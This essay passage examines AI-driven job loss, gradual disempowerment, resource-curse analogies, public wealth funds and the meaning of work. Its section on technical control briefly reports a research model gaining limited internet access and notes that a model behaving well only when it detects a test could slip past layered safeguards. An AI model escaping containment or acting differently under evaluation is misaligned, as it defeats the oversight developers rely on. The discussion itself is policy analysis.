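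Job loss in one country is mostly that country's own problem, so it is not a shared danger of this kind. This makes it a poor basis for an international agreement to slow research, since B has little reason to care about A's unemployed workers. But it also means that A may gain by slowing the use of AI at home, even if B does not, provided a slower transition would leave A's own people better off.

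Limiting AI would protect some jobs better than others. A country could limit the use of AI in its nursing homes without losing patients to foreign ones. If it limited AI in translation, clients could send their documents abroad, and its translators might lose their work anyway. Ricardo's warning about capital moving abroad applies to translators but hardly to nurses.

Companies in a race can briefly slow down on their own when they see a danger. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training (Axios, August 2026). It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Both pauses were for safety, and together they lasted less than four weeks, which is too short for a displaced worker to retrain.

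## Would learning to control AI keep people from becoming redundant?

Learning to control AI would not by itself keep people from becoming redundant, because a perfectly obedient machine can still replace everyone whose work it does. An accountancy firm could have a system that follows every instruction, never lies and stops as soon as a partner tells it to. If the partners told it to do the accounts, they could then dismiss forty accountants, even though the system had worked exactly as it should.

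Better technical control could speed up redundancy. If the system made a mistake in one set of accounts out of twenty, the firm would have to keep people to check them all. If it made one in ten thousand, the partners might decide that checking cost more than the mistakes did. Good hoped for a machine docile enough to explain how to control it, but a docile machine is also the easiest kind to replace a worker with.

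Technical control answers the fear that machines will act against their operators, but it does not determine who the operators are or who receives the income. Those are questions of social control. People need both, because a share in a machine that nobody can direct is not worth much.

### How well can people control AI now?

AI companies can usually get their systems to do useful work as instructed, but they cannot yet guarantee how the most capable ones will behave. In July 2026 OpenAI had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI now also monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses where a model can operate tools.

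OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes defence in depth, with separate safeguards for research, staff use and public release. If three independent safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, all three miss only one in a thousand. But safeguards are not always independent. A model that behaved well whenever it detected a test might get past all three by doing so.

OpenAI would like to write a "safety case" before continuing to train its most advanced models. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. Makers of aircraft and nuclear plants already use them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI called such cases an aspiration and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. A company has little reason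 to exaggerate the weakness of its own safeguards, so these admissions are fairly good evidence that technical control is incomplete.

### Can people learn control only by building?

Some people who accept that control of AI is incomplete argue that researchers can only learn to control it by building capable systems. This is partly right, because some faults do not appear in weaker systems. For example, an isolated environment looks secure when the model inside is too weak to break out, and researchers who had never tested a stronger model might still be relying on that environment.

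But this is a reason to build a capable system and study it, not to build the next one before finishing the study. Suppose a team needs six months to find and fix the main faults in each generation of models. The team can keep up if a new generation arrives every year, but if one arrives every three months, after two years it will have dealt with only four of eight generations.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts that pace matters. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the danger depends on how people build AI as well as on whether they build it. He announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow longer and that Anthropic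 had also delayed its next model.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says he thinks the two-week wait Amodei offered is absurdly short. He compares AI companies to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. If dangerous self-improvement were six model generations away, which Häggström considers optimistic, the waits would add up to 84 days. OpenAI was still describing new safeguards four months after its July incident, which suggests that two weeks is not long to learn from a new model. But Amodei called the wait an experiment and a first small step, and a company that waited much longer alone might lose its lead.

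*People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, proposes a different kind of limit. People would keep building smarter AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to them. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes OpenAI's reason, that even perfectly aligned AI may be "beyond our control" if it is "vastly beyond our understanding". Wiener had the same worry about intelligence and subservience. The limits might help people supervise machines, but they would protect few jobs, because a machine does not have to be much cleverer than an accountant to replace one.

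### Losing influence without a revolt

People could also lose control of events while every machine obeyed its operator. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen through many small replacements of people by AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies and states now serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
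2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because economies and states cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces people, this dependence shrinks, and people's deliberate choices carry less weight too.
4. Some institutions already profit from things that are bad for people, and AI will help them do so more effectively.
5. Losses in one area cause losses in others. A company that grows rich from AI can pay for political influence, for example, and use it to change the law in its favour.
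6. People may end up unable to command resources or affect decisions, and perhaps unable even to secure what they need to live.

The second step is easy to overlook because every modern state has needed its people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and staff offices. A president who orders troops to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse, and one who ruins the economy will collect less tax. If machines generated the revenue and replaced the troops and officials, a president could ignore the public more safely.

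Nobody has to intend this outcome. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* points out that it could happen even if developers prevented AI systems from scheming or seeking power. A tax office that automates its letters this year and its audits the next may have a good reason each time. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning each AI system with its operator's wishes is not enough, because the operators may be under pressure to do without people.

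The process could start while most people still have jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that workers will compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with independent AI agents. For example, a newspaper might let AI choose and frame its stories while its editors approve them. The editors would keep their jobs, but the newspaper would no longer express their judgement, because they would have made different choices themselves. If it is faster and cheaper than a rival that doesn't use AI this way, it may drive the rival out of business.

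A temporary loss of influence is less serious than a permanent one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also lose every realistic means of regaining their influence. If a ministry's officials had forgotten how to decide claims, it could train new ones as long as somebody still had the knowledge to teach them and the authority to change the system.

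### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument about the incentives of governments and companies. They compare AI that could replace most workers to oil. A government that lives on oil money does not need a productive population to tax, so it has less reason to pay for schools, roads and fair courts. Economists call the poor record of many such countries the "resource curse".

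Suppose it costs a government $100,000 to educate a child, who then pays an extra $150,000 in taxes over a working life. A government that cares only about money will build the school. If machines do the work and the extra tax falls to zero, the school only loses money. This also weakens the common reply that parents will always want human teachers, because somebody has to pay those teachers.

Drago and Laine offer a way to tell whether this is happening. According to The Intelligence Curse, company taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If the share from taxes on AI companies and the firms that serve them rose towards those two countries' oil shares, governments would be relying much less on their people.

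The record of oil states is mixed, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to whether rulers feared a revolt. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a national fund.

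Krugman calls the resource curse a "familiar though controversial proposition". Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that the United States and Canada became major economies partly through resource revenues and stayed democratic. So a government that doesn't need its people's taxes will not always neglect its people. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that such income is dangerous where citizens already have little power over their rulers. Drago and Laine themselves cite research finding that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not.

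AI could still be worse than oil in one respect. An oil state needs soldiers and clerks, and its rulers have to fear an uprising. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make uprisings much less threatening. That would remove the pressure on rulers that seems to have helped people in Oman.

### Votes, pensions and property

Pensioners are a good counterexample to the idea that people have power only while somebody needs their work. Few employers need them, but democratic governments pay them anyway and hesitate to cut their pensions. If a quarter of adults can protect their incomes by voting, a large majority made redundant by AI should be able to do so more easily.

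Pensioners do have advantages that such a majority would lack. Many workers have parents on pensions and expect to draw pensions themselves, so the people whose labour the state needs are on the pensioners' side. When pensioners win an election, human officials carry out the result. A government that tried to stay in office after losing would need thousands of officials, police and soldiers to cooperate. If obedient machines did those jobs, it would need only the few people who commanded them.

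In this situation, better technical control could make people less safe. An army of machines that always obeyed the president would be more dangerous to voters than an army of soldiers who might refuse orders. A machine army that also obeyed the courts would be less dangerous than one that obeyed only the president. Votes can protect people after their labour has lost its value only if the machines that enforce the law obey more than one authority.

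Property is another possible protection. Leontief thought horses would have prospered if they had owned stocks and bonds. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes letting AI agents act through companies owned by people, points out that the returns from automation will have to go somewhere. It concludes that the remedies for some kinds of disempowerment must be political. That is true, but people need political influence to adopt them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect people to be losing it. Most people also own too little to live on. Those who own more depend on courts to enforce their claims, and may entrust their money to AI systems whose decisions they cannot follow.

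Keeping a formal right also doesn't guarantee that anyone can use it. Every act of Parliament still needs the British monarch's approval, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. Shareholders and voters could likewise keep approving decisions they had no practical way to change.

AI could also strengthen citizens. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. A woman whose disability benefit had been stopped could then find the error in a long file that she could never have afforded a lawyer to read. This would help her use rights she already had, but not much if the government ignored her appeal or if the company supplying the AI depended on government contracts.

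*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. If progress stopped while a third of all work still needed people, those workers could strike, and states would still depend on their taxes. Recent progress gives little sign of a halt, but it is not certain that machines will learn to replace soldiers and officials in addition to clerks.

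Gradual disempowerment is therefore a danger, but not inevitable. The danger is greatest where rulers already answer to few people. In an established democracy, much of the outcome depends on what citizens secure while employers and governments still need them.

### Income or power?

Most current proposals would secure an income for people who lose work to AI, and fewer would secure power. The main types compare as follows:

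| Proposal | Income | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income, a regular payment to everyone | As long as the government keeps paying | Little, apart from the freedom to turn down a bad job |
| Shares in AI companies held by the state | Dividends, if the companies make profits | Votes in the companies, cast by whoever governs |
| Shares held by each citizen | The same | A legal claim that a government would have to confiscate |
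| Taxes on AI | Money that a government may spend on people | None directly |
| Decisions reserved for people | Wages for those who make them | The ability to refuse |

### Payments

In his June essay, Amodei recommends starting with measures to keep people in work. One is wage insurance, which would make up the difference when people had to take a lower-paying job, such as $20,000 a year for someone who went from $60,000 to $40,000. It would give nothing to people who don't find another job, or to graduates who never had one. If the demand for labour fell permanently, Amodei would add long-term support such as a basic income, paid for by taxing the relevant companies or capital gains.

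People who lost their wages would benefit most from these payments. AI companies would also benefit if the payments made the public less hostile, although under Amodei's plan the companies might pay much of the cost. Fortune (2026) reported that month that Anthropic had committed an initial $200 million to research on AI's effects on jobs and the economy. The research may produce better policies, but it does not give anyone a right to an income.

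Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution shifts the burden onto the state. A worker who loses one job can look for another employer, but a person living on a basic income depends on a single government. Her income is safe as long as voters can remove a government that cuts it.

Amodei has given the rich a selfish reason to share their wealth. In January, according to Fortune (2026), he told billionaires that if they did not support a good tax, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". His warning may persuade them now, but it will fail if AI makes the public powerless, because the rich will no longer have reason to fear a mob.

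### Ownership

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill to put shares of AI companies into a public fund, which would pay dividends and spend money on housing and other public needs (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026). The government would take half of each major company, and Sanders valued the fund at $7 trillion. *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a survey in which 69% of respondents supported making AI companies hand over half their stock.

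Seven trillion dollars is about $20,600 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 4% a year, each would receive about $820. Norway's fund, at the same rate, could pay each citizen $12,000. The American fund would have to grow almost fifteenfold to match that, and most companies that only build AI models were still losing money in January 2026, according to Fortune. A fund of this size would usefully supplement wages but not replace them, unless AI companies grew to take over much of the economy. The best argument for starting the fund early is that, in that case, it would grow when people needed it most.

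Owning half the shares could also give the public considerable power over AI companies, but the government would exercise it. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think critics of public shareholding overlook its civic benefits. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objects that such a large stake would give the government major control over the companies and a reason never to let them fail. The government would also have a reason to regulate them leniently, since a strict safety rule could reduce the value of its own fund. A state that relied on AI dividends for its revenue would resemble an oil state more than a state funded by income tax.

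*Who Gets the AI Money?* (Hembree, 2026) reports that President Trump has also said he wants the public to get a cut of the AI boom. His administration had already taken a stake in the chip maker Intel. *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) argues that the Norwegian and Alaskan funds can't be copied for AI because AI companies are too different from the industries behind those funds. An important difference is that Norway's oil fields could not be moved abroad, whereas an AI company can build its next data centre in another country.

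AI companies may welcome the government as a shareholder. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their difficulty making a profit. The public could then bear the companies' losses as well as share their gains.

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, a policy paper that it describes on the paper's web page as "early and exploratory". The fund would benefit every citizen, including those with no investments, according to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. According to The Decoder, the paper also recommends higher capital gains taxes for top earners, taxes on companies' AI earnings and trials of a four-day week without loss of pay. It treats access to AI as being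 as basic as literacy or electricity, which would help people who could not otherwise afford it and also bring OpenAI more customers.

The economist Lucia Velasco told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was "the most interested party" in the discussion and that its proposals would leave it significant freedom. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, connects OpenAI's paper with growing competition and the company's plan to sell shares to the public. These motives are a reason to ask who would set the size of the public's share and whether OpenAI would accept a large one, though they don't make a wealth fund a bad idea.

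Giving shares to individuals would avoid some of the problems with a state fund. Amodei mentions universal capital accounts, in which everyone would own investments. A new government could stop a basic income by changing a budget, but it would have to seize these accounts openly. But people who needed money might sell their shares cheaply, so the law would have to restrict sales. Millions of small shareholders would also find it hard to agree on how to vote.

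Wiener suggested worker ownership to Reuther. It gives power to people who know the business, but it does not help the young people an automated company no longer hires.

### Taxes before the need disappears

*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI by the token, the small unit of text that language models read and write. Besides slowing automation, a tax on AI can replace the revenue a government loses when people stop earning wages. But the paper warns that a state funded by AI revenue would lose its incentive to look after its citizens, so it calls for passing the tax before this happens.

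The paper overstates its comparison with oil states when it says that most citizens of Saudi Arabia, Oman and Venezuela live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with the fall in child deaths in Oman. Its advice to pass a tax early is better, because voters and workers could still force one through now over AI companies' opposition. But a future government could repeal the tax or spend the money on something else, so passing it early secures revenue for a time but does not settle who will control it.

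### Decisions that only people may make

Reserving some decisions for people does more to preserve their power than learning to control AI. Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons from domestic use, because trained people are more likely than machines to object to an unlawful order. He also wants courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons used elsewhere, perhaps by giving judges or a legal panel an off switch. These rules would help protect people from the state. They would also constrain Amodei's potential government customers, so this part of his essay is harder to explain as salesmanship. He adds that AI companies also need checks on their power.

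Reserving a decision for a person achieves little if that person merely signs what a machine recommends. An official who must approve 400 benefit decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. To give each claim 24 minutes, the ministry would need twenty officials. They would also have to know enough to disagree with the system and be able to do so without losing their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues regard such limits as stopgaps, since governments and companies that use them will be under pressure from rivals that do not. That pressure is weaker for a benefits office than for an army, because a benefits office has no foreign competitor.

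## Would being unneeded be bad if everyone were provided for?

Being unneeded would probably be bad for some people even if they had a good income for life. It is much less clear that it would be bad for most, because nearly all the evidence comes from people who were out of work while others around them had jobs.

To isolate the fear of being unneeded, suppose machines do everything employers used to pay people for, everyone has a comfortable and secure income, and people still control the machines. A nurse who loses her job in this world loses no money or political power, but patients no longer need her.

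### Keynes and the charwoman

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, Keynes worried about a world in which everyone is provided for. He thought people had evolved to struggle for subsistence, so winning that struggle would deprive mankind of "its traditional purpose", and he feared a general "nervous breakdown". He quoted the epitaph of an old cleaner who looked forward to doing "nothing for ever and ever", and remarked that people who work hard long for leisure until they get it.

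Keynes drew his evidence from people who already had leisure. He wrote that the wives of rich men no longer had to cook, clean and mend, but could find nothing they enjoyed more. The idle rich, whom he called "our advance guard", had mostly "failed disastrously". But many employers in 1930 refused to hire married women, so some of those wives may have wanted work they could not get. And the idle rich he described had "no associations or duties or ties", which might make anyone unhappy, with or without a job.

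Keynes expected people to use leisure better with experience. Until then, he wanted them to share the remaining work, perhaps in a fifteen-hour week. That would help only while people were still needed for some work. If machines could do all of it better, people could still work fifteen hours a week, but it would be more like a hobby because no one would need them to do it.

### Without work, or without any need for effort

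In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher argues that work usually makes people's lives worse, even if they do not notice all the harm, and that we should hasten its end. The claim about harm is hard to test, because he can treat anyone who likes their job as mistaken.

He worries more about machines taking over the rest of life. They could distract and manipulate people and make the world harder to understand. They could block achievement, since a researcher who has spent her life looking for a cure achieves much less if a machine finds it first. They could also turn people into "moral patients", who receive benefits but no longer bring anything about. Someone whose software chose her doctor, her holidays and the charities she supported might be very comfortable but decide almost nothing.

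Danaher considers two remedies. People could merge with machines to stay useful, but he thinks this carries practical and ethical risks. He prefers a life spent largely in virtual worlds, though he admits this looks at first like giving up.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well. The result is a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Matthew Hammerton (2024) explains in a review that Bostrom distinguishes "shallow redundancy", in which people have no jobs, from "deep redundancy", in which they have no practical reason to make an effort at anything. A person without a job still has to exercise to stay fit and study to learn Spanish. In a deeply redundant world, tiny robots could condition her body while she slept, and AI could edit the language into her brain.

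Bostrom regards shallow redundancy as the easier problem. He would educate people to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation in their leisure. For deep redundancy he suggests "artificial purpose", challenges that AI designs for people. Turing promised that intellectuals would have plenty to do in keeping up with the machines, which would then count as an artificial purpose. Bostrom also thinks that people could find meaning in loving and appreciating what is good, even if they could no longer add to it. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life has to produce something of value. Hammerton complains that Bostrom never shows how much pleasure or beauty would make up for a loss of meaning.

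Deep redundancy would probably never be complete. A boy in a school play wants his own father in the audience, and a machine that applauds more warmly would not replace him. But not everyone has a child or a close friend who needs them in this way. A job can give a lonely person colleagues who notice when she is away.

### What Jahoda thought a job provides

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda gave one of the best-known defences of work. As Paul, Scholl and colleagues (2023), in *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health*, explain, she argued that a job provides five things besides pay:

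- a structure for the day and the week
- regular contact with people outside the family
- a sense of being useful to others
- status, or recognition by other people
- a reason to be active

She thought hobbies and voluntary work could supply some of these, but seldom enough.

Her theory grew out of research in Marienthal, an Austrian village near Vienna whose textile factory closed in 1929. In the winter of 1931–32, about three-quarters of its families lived on unemployment payments. Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel describe in *Marienthal* (1933) how researchers collected life histories, asked villagers to record their days hour by hour, and watched the main street from a hidden window.

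The villagers had far more time than before but did less with it. Library loans fell by 49% in two years, although the library had stopped charging for them. Of 68 men walking down the main street, 46 stopped at least twice on the way, compared with five of 32 women. To describe the end of his morning, one man wrote only that "in the meantime midday comes around". After studying 100 needy families closely and getting to know the rest of the village, the researchers judged that 23% of all families were unbroken, 70% were resigned and 7% were broken.

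The women still had homes to run, and the researchers called them "merely unpaid, not really unemployed". Their days kept a structure that the men's had lost. But many wanted to go back to the factory, and one said this was "not only for the money", because she felt shut in at home.

Poverty could explain much of the villagers' resignation. Their income had fallen to about a quarter of normal wages. Monthly income for each adult, or the equivalent in children, averaged 34 schillings in the unbroken families, 30 in the resigned, 25 in the despairing and 19 in the apathetic. The researchers estimated that losing about five schillings was enough to move a family down one group. If a man stays indoors because he has cut up his coat to clothe his children, his behaviour is little evidence of how people would live with a comfortable income and nothing to do.

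### Is it only the money?

Later researchers tried to separate lost income from the other harms of unemployment. Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1995), in *Happiness and unemployment*, followed the same Germans over several years so that differences in temperament between people would not skew the results. They estimated that well over three-quarters of the harm to happiness did not come from lost income. Helliwell and Huang (2011), in *New measures of the costs of unemployment*, used two large American surveys and found that the other harms were several times as large as the harm from lower income. These estimates of the non-income harm may be somewhat too high, because people who lose a job may expect to earn less for years, which their current income does not reflect.

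But Winkelmann and Winkelmann also found that people who were neither working nor looking for work suffered much less than the unemployed, so lacking a job cannot be the only reason the unemployed suffer.

*Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) used German surveys from 1984 to 2009 in which people rated their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Among 2,115 people who retired from a job, the average stayed at about 7.2. Among 696 who retired after a long time unemployed, it rose from 6.12 to 6.47, although their days hardly changed and their incomes rose by only about 6%. The researchers think these people became more satisfied because society no longer expected them to have jobs. This fits other research they cite, in which the gap in satisfaction between employed and unemployed people was smaller in regions where unemployment was high.

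Retired people lack much of what Jahoda thought a job provides. Paul and colleagues combined 106 studies and found that retired people scored about 0.7 standard deviations below employed people on her five benefits taken together, while unemployed people scored about 0.6 below. Status was the main exception. Retired people scored only 0.16 below employed people on it, compared with 0.94 below for unemployed people.

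Together, these results suggest that people can do without much of what a job provides if nobody looks down on them for not having one. Usefulness may still matter, because in the same analysis a sense of being useful predicted mental health slightly better than status did. The German study also left out retired people who intended to return to work, and they may have disliked not working the most.

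In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Hussam, Kelley and colleagues compared the effects of work and money by randomly assigning 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh to three groups. One group had a part-time job for two months, walking around the camp and recording what their neighbours were doing. Another received the same amount of money without the job, and a third received only a small fee for answering surveys. Compared with the third group, the job raised an index of wellbeing by 0.21, while the money alone raised it by 0.06, too little to distinguish from zero. After eight weeks, 69% of the workers were willing to work another week without pay.

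This is good evidence that work can help people in ways that money does not. But the camp had managed without this job before the researchers designed it, so people may benefit from work even when nobody badly needs the results. That should encourage Bostrom, since the job was similar to an artificial purpose. The workers also felt more valuable to their families, but it is hard to know whether they would have if their families had already had everything they needed.

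Lottery winners seem closer to the imagined world because they no longer need a wage, but winning doesn't make them redundant. A winner who keeps her job still has people relying on her, and one who resigns has usually chosen to and can look for another job if she gets bored.

### If nobody else worked either

In all these cases, other people were still working, which could make redundancy look worse than it would be if it happened to everyone. An unemployed man of forty may dread meeting strangers because they will ask what he does, but if nobody had a job, the question would not shame him. Jahoda and colleagues similarly suspected that where only some people had lost their jobs, despair might set in at a higher income than it did in Marienthal, where nearly everyone had lost theirs together.

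It could also make redundancy look better than it would be. A pensioner can look back on forty years of work, and her children may still ask her advice about their own jobs. Someone who turned twenty in a world without work would have neither. Even Marienthal, the closest of these cases, was surrounded by places where people still had jobs, and for a long time the villagers hoped the factory would reopen.

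### Is this a reason not to build the machines?

Some people conclude that if being unneeded would be bad, nobody should build machines that would make us unneeded. To justify this, they would have to show that the lost purpose outweighs the disease and drudgery the machines could end, and that people could not find purpose in their own projects, in caring for others or in play.

The loss of purpose could be large if it affected everyone. Suppose 100 million people each became half a point less satisfied with life, about half the gap between employed and long-term unemployed people in the German surveys. The loss would be 50 million points a year. If the machines also found treatments that saved 100,000 lives a year, and each person saved lived another twenty years at 7 points, the gain would be 14 million points. The machines would have to save about 360,000 lives a year to make up for the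 loss.

But this calculation allows a great many mild disappointments to outweigh deaths, which many people would reject. It also assumes that the average person would become less satisfied, whereas Germans who retired from jobs did not. If the average loss were close to zero, saving even a few lives would be enough to outweigh it.

There is also something wrong with preserving other people's problems so that we can be useful. A doctor who hoped a disease would survive because she enjoyed treating it would be putting her own purpose ahead of her patients' health. Being needed is often valuable because it lets us help someone, and that person would usually be better off not needing the help.

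Losing work can also free people from drudgery. The Marienthal villagers missed their mill, even though its dust and noise had damaged their health. Their doctor said that 90% of the workers had once been potential tuberculosis cases, and that the adults' health at first improved after the mill closed. People who write about the meaning of work tend to have more interesting jobs than mill workers do, so they may overestimate how much other people would miss their jobs.

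The evidence on other sources of purpose is mixed but fairly hopeful. Paul and colleagues found no significant difference between homemakers and employed people on Jahoda's five benefits, although the data are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. In Marienthal, some families grew tulips and carnations where they could have grown potatoes, because "one needs also something for the soul". The theatre club put on four productions in the year the factory closed and ten the year after, though its manager said the actors had lost some of their enthusiasm. People still enjoy chess, decades after computers began to beat the best players.

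Chess will not satisfy everyone. A mathematician who wants to discover something nobody knows cannot do so by solving a puzzle that a machine has already solved. Danaher is right that she would lose something important, and a survey might miss that loss if she became content with less. But most people do not make discoveries at work now, so her loss is a better reason to sympathize with her than to deny everyone else the machines.

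Bostrom's distinction suggests a more limited objection. Machines that ended paid work could remove most drudgery while leaving people reasons to exercise, study and look after one another. If machines removed those reasons too, people would lose more purpose and might gain much less in health or comfort. Holding back this second step is therefore easier to justify than holding back the first.

People might not need a ban to do this, because anyone who wanted to learn Spanish the slow way could refuse to have it edited into her brain. In *Erewhon*, people had to keep up with their neighbours' machines to make a living. A secure income would remove that pressure, but not every kind of rivalry. Keynes thought that the desire to feel superior to others might be insatiable, so some people would probably edit their brains to get ahead, and others might then feel they had to do the same.
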